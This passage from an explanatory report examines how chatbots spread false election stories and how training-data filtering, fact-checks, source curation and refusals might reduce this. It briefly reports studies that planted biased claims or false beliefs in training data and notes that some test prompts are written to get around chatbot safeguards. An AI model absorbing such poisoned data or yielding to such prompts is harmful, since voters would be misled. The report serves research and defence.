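| ChatGPT gave the wrong date for the Scottish election | Unclear | The date it gave could come from another event or from nowhere |

The "made up" label is the hardest to prove. Researchers can show that an answer came from a false source by finding that source, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none existed. A deleted post or an untranslated page could have contained the same accusation.

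These examples also can't show which kind of error is most common, because journalists and researchers are more likely to publish a striking error, such as an invented expenses scandal, than a mundane one, such as a missing candidate. ISD's test is the most informative here because ISD counted outdated and inaccurate answers separately. The two were about equally common in English.

### Do chatbot users end up misinformed?

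People can learn from a source that makes mistakes, so an error rate doesn't show whether chatbots leave voters worse informed. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this directly, as it explains in AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*

The institute first surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the time of the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had looked for information directly relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. Chatbot use has probably grown. Demos reported that 20% of adults used AI to find information about the May 2026 elections, based on a survey of 2,005 people described in Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation*. The two surveys asked about different elections and somewhat different uses, so the increase is only a rough estimate.

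The institute then ran randomized trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7 with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. They researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. The other two topics provided a comparison, since people's ratings might change a little just from answering twice.

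After doing the research, participants believed true claims more and false claims less. The improvement was almost the same with chatbots as with search engines. It appeared for all four topics and held even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

This study provides better evidence about harm than any of the audits because it measured what people believed afterward. It suggests that occasional errors don't cancel out what people learn from chatbots about major political issues. The institute acknowledges that it tested only a few models, in short sessions and in one country.

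The trials also used subjects that journalists and researchers have covered for decades. Participants didn't look up registration deadlines or candidates in small constituencies, the topics on which the other tests found many of their errors. Someone who gets one detail of climate policy wrong may still understand the subject better than before, but a voter who gets the registration deadline wrong may be unable to vote.

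## Changing the training data: filtering and added fact-checks

Developers could try to keep false election stories out of a chatbot's answers by changing the text its model learns from. They could remove pages that spread a story, label pages by source, or add pages that correct the story. These are forms of data curation, which means choosing, filtering, de-duplicating or adding documents before training. Developers already curate their data heavily, but according to Churina and colleagues, this curation typically filters out toxic and low-quality text and rarely addresses factual reliability.

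### What the usual filters can detect

The team behind Olmo 3 named its training collection Dolma 3. The steps that produced it would affect a false article about burned ballots in Marlow County as follows:

| Step | What it does | Effect on the false article |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Keeps a page's main text and drops its code | The article stays, but a footer saying that the site is satire might not |
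| Site blocklist | Drops spam and adult sites | None, unless the article's site is on the list |
| Rule-based filters | Drop pages with an unusual length, too many symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases | Only badly formatted versions go |
| Language filter | Keeps only English pages | Versions in other languages go, and so do corrections in those languages |
| De-duplication | Drops copies and near-copies | Copies go, but retellings stay |
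| Topic and quality classifiers | Sort pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels | A fluent article scores well whether or not it is true |

Only the blocklist depends on who published a page. A developer could add sites known for false stories, such as the Pravda sites whose pages DFRLab found in Common Crawl. This would take little effort, but it would miss every copy on unlisted sites, where most of the scripted Chinese text in CulturaX appeared.

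De-duplication can remove some outdated voting rules from the training data. Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled version in each group of near-copies. If Marlow County changes only the deadline on its registration page, the old and new versions are near-copies, and de-duplication should remove the old one. A newspaper article about the old deadline would stay because it isn't a near-copy of the new page.

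The team cut repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words) but kept at least one copy of each. This could remove a propaganda paragraph pasted into an unrelated page, but a single sentence about burned ballots would be too short to be cut.

Repetition alone is not a useful warning sign. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which pages with more duplicates tended to be higher quality. A news agency's report on the Marlow count might appear on hundreds of newspaper sites, so a filter that treated frequent copying as suspicious could remove the best account of what happened.

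The quality classifier has a large effect on the training data. Only 3.15 billion of the 9.7 billion web documents left after de-duplication were used in the final mix. Because the classifier scores explanatory writing higher, a detailed account of how workers supposedly burned the ballots could outrank a two-line denial from the county.

The team decided how much text to take from each topic by training many small models on different mixes and comparing their scores on tests of math, code and general knowledge. None of those tests measured whether a model repeats political rumors, so a mix could make that problem worse without affecting the scores used to choose it.

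### How much unwanted text gets through

Graf and colleagues measured what these filters do to text that doesn't belong in a collection. They inserted short test comments into saved copies of web pages, not into live sites, and processed the pages with the tools that produced Dolma 3. About 72% of the comments survived text extraction. The pages then went through three filters:

| Filter | Share of the remaining pages that passed |
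|---|---|
| Rule-based | 28.8% |
| Language | 40.4% |
| Quality | 47.1% |

Together, the filters passed 5.5% of the pages, and de-duplication made no difference. Only 3.4% of the sampled pages had reader comments, so the pages that still had a test comment at the end made up about 0.13% of the whole sample.

The 5.5% pass rate is weak evidence that the filters caught most of the comments, because these filters discard most of the web anyway. The rule-based and language filters passed about 12% of the test pages, compared with 15% of all the documents considered for Dolma 3. Pages with their original comments passed all three filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with test comments.

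The filters assess whole documents, so they mostly rejected the pages for other reasons. A false comment can pass because the article above it is well written. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text during extraction, so developers can drop the comments or filter them more strictly.

Some developers have a model rewrite web pages in a cleaner style before training. This doesn't solve the problem either, because a good rewriting model preserves a page's claims, including the false ones. In Graf and colleagues' test, about two-thirds of the planted claims favoring one company over another survived rewriting, though it removed less natural material, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense.

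In the team's training experiments, biased text that made up 0.1% of the tokens raised the models' preference for the favored company by these amounts:

| Model size (parameters) | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Post-training weakened the effect in every model, especially the larger ones, although it included no examples about these companies. In the largest model, the remaining effect was about the same whether biased text made up 0.001% of the tokens (2.3 points) or 0.1% (2.6 points).

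This is some evidence that a frequency effect in a base model can largely disappear in the finished chatbot. The evidence is limited because differences of two or three points could be partly noise, and a preference between two companies isn't a belief about an event. By contrast, the beliefs Zhang and colleagues planted lasted through post-training.

### Which sites admit AI crawlers

Publishers affect the training data before any filter runs. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to specify which pages crawlers may visit. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier research found that the major AI crawlers generally follow these rules.

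Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files on 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, using ratings from the organization Media Bias/Fact Check. They found that 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Archived copies show that only 23% of the reputable sites did so in September 2023. The gap was similar for individual crawlers in May 2025:

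| Crawler | Reputable sites barring it | Misinformation sites barring it |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 42.2% | 3.0% |

Suppose that 200 reputable sites each publish one page refuting the Marlow story, and 100 misinformation sites each publish one page asserting it. If Common Crawl obeys the files, it will save about 103 of the refutations and 97 of the assertions. A model trained on these pages would learn from nearly equal numbers of each, even though the web has twice as many refutations.

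The real gap in access is probably smaller than the gap in robots.txt rules. Some sites refuse crawlers directly, regardless of those rules. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under ClaudeBot's name, about a quarter of the sites in each group refused. A developer can also license a newspaper's articles or find copies of them on sites that allow crawling. The researchers didn't examine any training data, so they can't tell how much its mix of sources has changed.

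Blocking AI crawlers should matter more for new stories than for old ones. Journalists refuted the claims about the 2020 election years before most of these restrictions existed, so crawlers had time to save their articles. Reporting on a 2026 rumor is more likely to be blocked, and local reporting may be especially scarce. The three most restrictive sites in the study, which each barred 54 AI crawlers, belong to regional newspapers in Arkansas and Tennessee. Papers like these would be the main source of reliable news about a county's ballots.

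Newspapers have good reasons to block crawlers, including protecting work they sell. But a publisher that wants chatbots to have its corrections could still let crawlers read its fact-checks and election guides, since robots.txt can set different rules for different parts of a site. Hardly any publishers do this. Reputable sites completely banned 98.4% of the AI crawlers they named in their robots.txt files.

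### Removing the story

The best evidence that filtering works comes from research on biological weapons rather than elections. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

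In a test that scored each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the removed subject. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. They also resisted relearning the subject during further training on 300 million tokens about it. Safeguards added in post-training, which teach a model not to mention what it has learned, failed much sooner.

However, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Removing the Marlow story from training data therefore wouldn't stop a chatbot from repeating it after finding it through search.

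Election stories are also harder to filter. O'Brien and colleagues could discard both accurate and inaccurate documents because they wanted the model to know nothing about the subject. A keyword filter for "Marlow County" and "ballots" would remove the official results and the refutations along with the rumor. To remove only the rumor, a developer needs a classifier that can tell documents that assert it from documents that deny it.

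Even a good classifier would remove many accurate pages, because false pages are a small minority. Suppose that 10,000 of a million pages about elections are false, and that a classifier flags 90% of the false pages and 2% of the accurate ones. It would flag 9,000 false pages and 19,800 accurate ones, so more than two-thirds of the pages it removed would be accurate.

Refutations are at particular risk because they repeat the claims that they deny. The next table returns to the invented collection of 900 documents that assert the Marlow story and 100 that refute it:

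| Change to the collection | Assert | Refute | Share that assert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Remove 90% of assertions | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Remove 90% of assertions and half of refutations | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Add 900 refutations | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |

If the balance of false claims and refutations in the training data determines which version a model tends to repeat, removing half of the refutations along with the false claims undoes much of the benefit of filtering. Adding refutations can produce the same balance without a classifier, but someone has to write them.

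O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the removed knowledge with false information. They had a model rewrite biology papers to include errors, then added the results to the training data. This didn't suppress the unwanted knowledge any better than filtering alone. They suspect that rewriting each document separately failed to produce a consistent set of false beliefs.

That would fit Krestnikov's finding that models learn a shared false rule more readily than random errors. The finding is also a reason to remove consistently told false stories from the training data first.

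### Labelling pages by source

A developer could put a label before a page's text, such as "county election office" or "site with a record of false stories", instead of deleting the page. The model could then learn how claims differ between sources, and the developer could ask it to answer like the reliable ones. Pages that refute false stories or report real fraud would stay in the training data.

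There is little evidence on whether this would work for false stories. The closest test, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), concerns toxic language. It compared several ways to make a 1-billion-parameter model less toxic, including two that label the training text. One adds a toxicity score to each text, and the other adds a sentence labeling it toxic or non-toxic. When the model is used, the prompt includes the label for non-toxic text.

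The labels reduced the model's toxicity score from 41 out of 100 to 22 or 19 on one test, but only from 31 to 28 or 30 on another. They also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The labels described each text rather than its publisher. Toxicity is easier than falsehood to recognize from wording.

Slocum and colleagues' experiments give a reason for doubt, because making the sources in their false documents look more credible made no clear difference. Labeling every document in a collection consistently might work better than such cues, but no one tried this in these studies.

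A label for a whole site would also be wrong for some of its pages. A reputable newspaper may publish a reader's false comment about burned ballots, and an unreliable site may copy an accurate news report. Developers would have to assign the labels themselves, because a propagandist could write "official source" at the top of a page.

### Adding fact-checks

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four leading models on 63 fabricated stories from eight influence operations. Of the 2,268 answers, 81% correctly rejected the story, 3% repeated it and 16% left its truth unclear.

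The models rejected a story 93% of the time if at least one member of the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checking organizations, had debunked it, and 76% of the time if none had. The study found that even one published fact-check could turn a hedged answer into a rejection.

The difference is large, but the comparison involves few stories. An overall rate of 81% implies that only about 30% of the answers concerned debunked stories. If the models received the same number of questions about each story, about 19 of the 63 stories had been debunked. Fact-checkers also don't choose stories at random. They may prefer stories that are popular or easy to disprove, and other journalists may have covered the same ones.

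The study's explanation is that models learned the corrections in training. In an exploratory analysis, models used the vocabulary of fact-checks that had appeared before their training data ended. This gives the explanation some support, since a model that had merely guessed that a story was false would be less likely to choose the same words. Developers could get stronger evidence by adding fact-checks to the training data for a random half of a set of stories, then comparing the model's answers about the two halves.

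One fact-check could matter even though models usually learn little from a fact that appears in only a few documents. Other sites may have quoted or reworded the fact-check, in which case the model saw it more than once. The false story may also have appeared on few pages, so the fact-check had little false text to counter. In either case, the number of published fact-checks would understate how much corrective text the model received.

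Fact-checks are scarce. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 400 organizations worldwide produce only about 110,000 a year. If a year's fact-checks were all in English and all survived filtering, they would make up about 0.001% of the web documents left in Dolma 3 after de-duplication.

Developers could raise that share by repeating fact-checks, as Ettinger and colleagues did with their best web pages, which they repeated up to seven times. Rewording the fact-checks might be better than exact repetition, since models in *Hubble* learned usable details from varied versions of a biography. Developers would need to check the new versions for errors, because a mistake in one fact-check could end up in every version of it.

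Corrections probably work best when a model sees them before the false story or in the same training run. When Tian and Rizoiu corrected models that had already learned a falsehood, the models gave the right answer again, but the decisions that depended on it didn't always recover.

### Does a model need to see false stories to reject them?

Some researchers object that removing bad text leaves a model unable to recognize it. Li and colleagues provide the best-known evidence. They trained models on the same amount of clean web text and added different amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abusive content. They then tried to make each model less toxic. These are the toxicity scores on one test, out of 100:

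| Method of reducing toxicity | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Post-training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Post-training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| A small change to the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The added text made the untreated model more toxic but made the toxicity easier to remove. Li and colleagues think the model learned a clearer internal distinction between toxic and ordinary language, which later methods could use to remove the toxicity. The benefit varied by method, and it shrank for the last one when more than 10% of the data came from 4chan.

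*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) also found that filtering out toxic text made a model slightly worse at identifying it. Removing about 9% of one collection lowered the model's score for identifying toxic text by 1.0 and its score for producing such text by 18.1, a tradeoff a developer might well accept.

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering produced a more lasting safeguard than post-training, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues' results. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the filters removed different kinds of content. A model can pick up a tendency, such as using abusive language, from many kinds of text, and it may need examples to learn what to avoid. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so removing them can prevent the model from learning it.

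A false election story is more like precise knowledge. To deny that workers burned ballots in Marlow County, a model needs an account of what happened in the storeroom, not hundreds of pages repeating the false claim. Recognizing the general style of an election conspiracy theory may be more like recognizing toxicity, but the many famous stories about 2020 already provide examples of that style.

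The objection is strongest against removing every mention of a story. A model trained that way would have no information to counter the rumor when a user or a search result supplied it. If the developer removes only assertions of the story and keeps refutations, the training data still includes the story, along with the reasons it is false. This makes accurate filtering more important, because a careless filter would remove the refutations too.

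Models can also reject stories that have no certified fact-check, and did so 76% of the time in the study of influence operations. Ordinary news reports about the same events may explain some of those rejections, so the figure doesn't show how models handle a story that is completely new to them.

### Who decides, and how long it takes

Someone has to decide which stories are false. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the site ratings they used rely on human judgment and mainly cover English-language sources. A rating of a whole site is also a poor guide to individual claims. A filter that removed accusations of ballot fraud would also remove accurate reports of the fraud in North Carolina's 9th District in 2018.

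Many claims can't yet be labeled true or false when a developer has to classify them. On the morning after the Marlow count, officials might know that ballots had burned but not why. A page calling the fire suspicious could turn out to be right, and a developer who deleted it would be enforcing a conclusion that investigators hadn't reached.

Large-scale filtering also gives developers a power that resembles censorship. If a developer deleted pages to satisfy a government, users could not see what was missing. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none said precisely what or how much they had removed.

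Adding fact-checks also requires judgment, but it leaves the disputed pages in the training data. A developer could publish the list of added documents for outsiders to inspect, and correct it when a fact-checker made a mistake. Publishing a list of deleted sites would also let outsiders inspect the developer's choices, although propagandists might use it to see when they need to move to a new address.

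Filtering takes little computing power. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% as much as training the model. Training a new model on the changed data takes much more, since pretraining accounted for more than 90% of the computing power in Olmo 3's development.

Changing the training data is also slow. Olmo 3 came out nearly a year after its web data ended, and its separate copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023. Developers can update an existing model more quickly by continuing its training on recent pages, but in the first days of a rumor, those pages may contain many assertions of it and few corrections. Churina and colleagues found that continued training can overwrite even well-known facts when most of the added text about them is false.

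A fact-check published the morning after the Marlow count could therefore help a future model reject the story when people retell it before the next election. But voters who asked a chatbot about the fire that day could get the fact-check only if the chatbot searched the web.

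## Changing what the chatbot looks up: sources, official links and refusals

To stop a rumor in the week it starts, a company has to change what its chatbot looks up and how it uses the results. For example, a voter might ask "Did Marlow County burn ballots?" the morning after the count, when the web has ten pages with the false story and one short statement from the county.

### From the question to the cited answer

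A chatbot that can search usually goes through six steps. The false story can get in, or drop out, at any of them:

| Step | How the false story can get in | What could keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | The model answers from training, which may include an old or false account | A rule that election questions always trigger a search |
| Writing queries | The query copies the voter's phrase "burn ballots", which mostly rumor pages use | A second query in neutral words |
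| Ranking pages | The search engine puts copies of the rumor first | Blocklists, or higher ranks for official sites and newsrooms |
| Reading pages | The model relies on a rumor page or misreads the county's statement | Giving the model each page's publisher and date |
| Composing the answer | The answer presents both accounts as equally sound | A rule to decline when no reliable page turns up |
| Citing | A reputable link appears beside a claim that the page doesn't support | A check of each claim against its linked page |

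A model with access to search doesn't always use it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. With search available, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of 6,137 answers and did worse than without search. OpenAI's GPT-4o Search included a link in 64% of its answers and did much better than plain GPT-4o.

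The wording of a query affects the results. In January 2026, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam collected Google's AI summaries about two conspiracy theories for *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*. The older theory is that aircraft trails are secret weather programs, and the newer one is that "15-minute cities", a planning idea, are a plot to control residents. Searches with loaded words, such as "15 minute city segregation", produced notably different summaries from neutral searches. Most summaries for loaded searches still rejected the theories, but 12.5% of those about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Google explained that the summaries "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query".

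Even when two users get identical search results, a model may cite different pages for each. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the 2026 US midterms and fixed the search results in advance to rule out differences caused by the search engine. Some runs included a stored note about the user, like the ones chatbots keep from earlier conversations. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 percentage points, though the effect varied a lot between models. A note that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited.

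Hagar counted citations, not false answers, so the voter who distrusts the media wasn't necessarily misinformed. But auditors who use fresh accounts would miss this effect, and a company can't remove it by improving its search engine.

### Silence or error

A chatbot can also decline to answer. Refusals were common in 2024, and NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports what happened as they disappeared. In August 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on ten false claims with its usual three kinds of prompt, according to Euronews (2025). The table compares the results with those from a year earlier:

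| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim | 51% | 65% |

The last row follows from a NewsGuard (2025) press release that combines false answers and refusals into a single failure rate. That rate fell from 49% to 35%, so the chatbots gave more good answers, even though they also gave more false ones.

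NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers to web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they would once have declined and exposed them to unreliable pages. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that companies had given their chatbots web access and updated them to decline less often.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%, so the drop in refusals can't account for the whole increase in false answers. Perplexity, which was already a search product in 2024, refused no questions that August and refuted every claim. A year later it repeated 46.67% of the claims, according to The Decoder.

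Each round also tests only ten claims, and the claims change from round to round. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a false-answer rate of 20%, so the rate rose by 15 points in the month before the August test, almost as much as in the whole year. NewsGuard suggests that July was easier because fewer breaking stories had spread before fact-checkers could address them. In January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). These rounds are good evidence that chatbots often repeat new false claims, but weaker evidence that the problem doubled.

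Chatbots had stopped refusing questions by August 2025, when they gave 14 more refutations and 17 more false answers per 100 questions than in August 2024. Assuming a refusal does neither good nor harm, voters gained from this change only if a refutation does more than 17/14, or about 1.2, times as much good as a false answer does harm.

That calculation applies only to the kind of question NewsGuard asks. All the claims it tests are false, and a third of its prompts are written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Refusing to answer does more harm on broader political subjects, since people in the AI Security Institute's trials learned about as much from chatbots as from search engines.

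### Choosing better sources

A company could instead let its chatbot keep answering but have it read better pages. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, measured how credible the pages that chat assistants read were. They tested four assistants, with web search on, using 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles, 20 on each of five subjects. Some prompts were written as if by a fact-checker and others as if by someone who believed the claim.

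| Assistant | Sources per answer | Answers citing a disinformation site | Statements that cited pages supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 4% | 74% |

The assistants that cited the most pages also cited disinformation sites most often, presumably in part because a longer list is more likely to include a bad source. In answers about the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network. Asking questions in a believer's words made little difference overall. For GPT-4o, it raised the non-credible share of sources from 1.8% to 2.7%.

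All four assistants did worst on local claims, where credible pages supported 53% to 67% of their statements, compared with 81% to 87% on health. For answers about a local election rumor, the share would probably be closer to the local range.

Perplexity had the most credible sources in this test but did badly in NewsGuard's August 2025 round. The two tests measured different things, so the results don't contradict each other. One likely reason they differ is that Vykopal and colleagues used claims that fact-checkers had already covered, whereas NewsGuard picks claims that are still spreading. Preferring reliable pages does little to help an assistant until someone has written reliable pages about the claim.

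An institution that runs its own chatbot can restrict it to documents it has vetted. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with open search before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the EU. An information service at the University of Iceland used Google's Gemini models to answer 287 questions twice, once from about 670 of its own expert-written articles and once from the web.

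Five experts reviewed the answers and flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers they checked (65 of 187), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the service's own articles far less often, and only for being out of date. Those articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so many questions about 2026 had no match in them, and the model declined to answer those questions instead of making something up.

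The experiment also tested an easy compromise: listing trusted sites in the model's instructions and telling it to prefer them. This raised the share of citations that went to those sites only from 12% to 21%. In its 287 web answers, the system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. A company that wants its chatbot to use preferred sources should therefore build the list into the search software, since instructions alone may have little effect.

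An expert's flag doesn't prove the answer was wrong. However, well-written and relevant answers were no more likely than others to have trustworthy sources, so a reader couldn't judge the sources by the quality of the writing.

DeVerna and colleagues report the largest gain from chosen sources. They scored models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages a model's F1 scores for PolitiFact's six ratings. Each F1 score reflects both how often the model was right when it gave that rating and how many of the claims with that rating it found. Without search, standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports 0.27 for the same setup without the summaries.

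The summaries made the task much easier, because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the system supplied six summaries, the right one was among them 98% of the time, so a model mostly had to find it and copy the rating. This is strong evidence that models will use a relevant fact-check when they have one, but little evidence of how they handle claims that nobody has checked.

Ordinary web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, about four-fifths of the gain from the summaries, and nearly half of GPT-4o Search's answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article. DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from web search moderate, which understates this result. For famous claims with a published fact-check, a good search engine may provide most of the benefit of a curated collection.

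Someone also has to defend any list of preferred sources. GPT-4o Search and its smaller version mostly cited highly rated sites, but those sites leaned left on average, even when PolitiFact was excluded. A candidate who lost in Marlow County could point to that lean as a reason to distrust the chatbot's answer about the ballots. Einarsson and colleagues are cautious about having a public body restrict sources, and suggest that services could disclose their sources or let users limit which sites a query draws on.

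### What blocking leaves in place

Blocking the worst sites is easier to defend than ranking all the others, but it is less effective. Suppose a chatbot reads the top five results about Marlow County and its blocklist covers four of the ten rumor pages. The next pages in the ranking replace the blocked ones, so the chatbot could still read the county's statement and four copies of the rumor. Something similar happened when Copilot switched from Pravda sites to the network's social media posts.

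A company could screen for known false claims instead of known sites. NewsGuard counts only 207 false claims in the millions of articles it attributes to the Pravda network in 2024, so a fairly short list would cover many pages, including copies on domains not yet on any blocklist. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this approach, because AI companies use its data for their safeguards. The approach fails in the first hours of a new rumor, before anyone has added it to the list.

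Copies may also matter because chatbots appear to treat frequent repetition of a claim as a sign that it is reliable, according to NewsGuard's July 2025 report. This would be an effect of repetition in search results, separate from any effect in training. However, NewsGuard formed this impression from reading answers and didn't test it by varying the number of copies.

A false claim doesn't have to be repeated across sources to appear in an AI answer. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) describes an AI summary that named Jake Paul as the winner of a fight. The summary cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won.

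### When the source is right and the answer is wrong

A model can also misreport what is on a reliable page. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches on Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. They collected 7,583 AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its ordinary results, and split them into 98,020 claims. They then used another language model to compare each claim with the pages the overview cited.

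The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, the pages didn't contain the information, and for the other 4.1%, they contradicted the claim or each other. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, although according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The 7.0% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers left out social media posts and couldn't read paywalled text. An unsupported claim can still be true. But the automated checking seems sound, as it matched human judgments on 98 of 100 sampled claims.

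More credible sources would do little about this problem. A source's credibility had almost no relationship with whether it supported the overview's claims (a correlation of 0.045, where 0 means none). On political searches, the sources in overviews were also more credible than the ordinary results on the same page, scoring 0.737 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.670.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found a less favorable balance on political queries. Sites with questionable ratings made up 11.4% of the sources in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini, compared with 10.6% in ordinary search. The two studies differ less than they first appear to, because the ratings covered only about half of the sources and the gap between AI Overviews and ordinary search is small.

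A test by the startup Oumi for the New York Times suggests that AI answers can become more accurate but harder to verify from their links. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the overviews were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers that a reader couldn't verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%. Google said the study had "serious holes".

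Oumi also reports that about half of all overviews contained facts that the cited sources didn't support. This is compatible with the one-in-nine figure for single claims, because the overviews that Xu and colleagues studied contained about 13 claims each. A voter who reads a whole overview is therefore much more likely to see an unsupported claim than one who reads a single claim.

In the Marlow case, the county's page might say that officials are investigating a storeroom fire. If a chatbot summarized this by saying they are investigating "reports that workers burned ballots", it would link to an official source and still spread the accusation.

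### Links instead of answers

On election questions, companies have often added official links to AI answers or withheld the answers. X added a notice to Grok's answers, and Google gave no AI answers when Proof News tested it with rumors in 2024.

AI Overviews were also rare on politics in general, appearing on 7.5% of political searches in Xu and colleagues' sample, compared with 13.7% of all searches. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* suggests that their absence may be a safeguard against misinformation. That is plausible, and Google says it limits overviews on sensitive subjects. But overviews were even rarer on beauty and fashion (3.5%), so a low rate alone doesn't prove that Google was being cautious.

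Whether an overview appeared depended more on a search's phrasing than on its subject. Overviews appeared on 64.7% of searches that began with a question word and 9.5% of the rest. Someone who types "Did Marlow County burn ballots?" may therefore be more likely to get a summary than someone who types "Marlow County ballots".

Withholding a summary prevents errors in it. This helps with registration deadlines, which are usually correct on official pages. It may also help with new foreign hoaxes, on which AI summaries failed more often than ordinary search in NPR's test. But chatbots failed less often, so replacing a chatbot's answer with links could remove a good refutation.

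A link below a full answer is a weaker measure, because people who already have an answer are less likely to look further. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. The experiment didn't test official election links, but it gives little reason to expect many voters to check a wrong deadline, stated confidently, against the state's website. In States United's tests, ChatGPT also didn't supply the link consistently.

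Official links also depend on the pages behind them, some of which may be missing or out of date.

Companies may also have legal reasons to withhold summaries. Kasianenko and colleagues note that a Munich court found Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, despite Google's argument that it warns users about possible errors.

### Filling the void

None of these measures can supply a fact-check that nobody has written. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, has tested whether publishing one changes chatbots' answers. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, then asked again afterward.

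In the first five months, the charity recorded 39 major errors. Its lists show 33 from before publication and six from after, five of which repeated an earlier mistake. If the reporters asked every question again, 28 of the 33 original errors had disappeared.

One of the corrected errors concerned an election. Grok and one Gemini model had mistaken a Green Party candidate's campaign video in Bengali for a victory celebration, and both identified it correctly after the fact-check came out. In another case, Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

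Several corrected answers drew on Full Fact's own articles, which is fairly direct evidence that a single fact-check can change an answer within days. Some of the improvement could also have come from other outlets' reporting or from the passage of time. A comparison with similar claims that nobody had checked would show how many answers improve without a fact-check.

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said its own website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them later. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and said it mattered that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Many of the claims were about pictures, so the results may not carry over to written rumors.

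Election offices can publish accurate information before a rumor starts. Before the election, Marlow County could publish a page on how it stores mail ballots, how it records damage and how affected voters get replacements. On the night of the fire, it could add the number of damaged ballots and what officials know about the cause. The page would need to include the phrase "burned ballots", because a voter's query will probably contain it.

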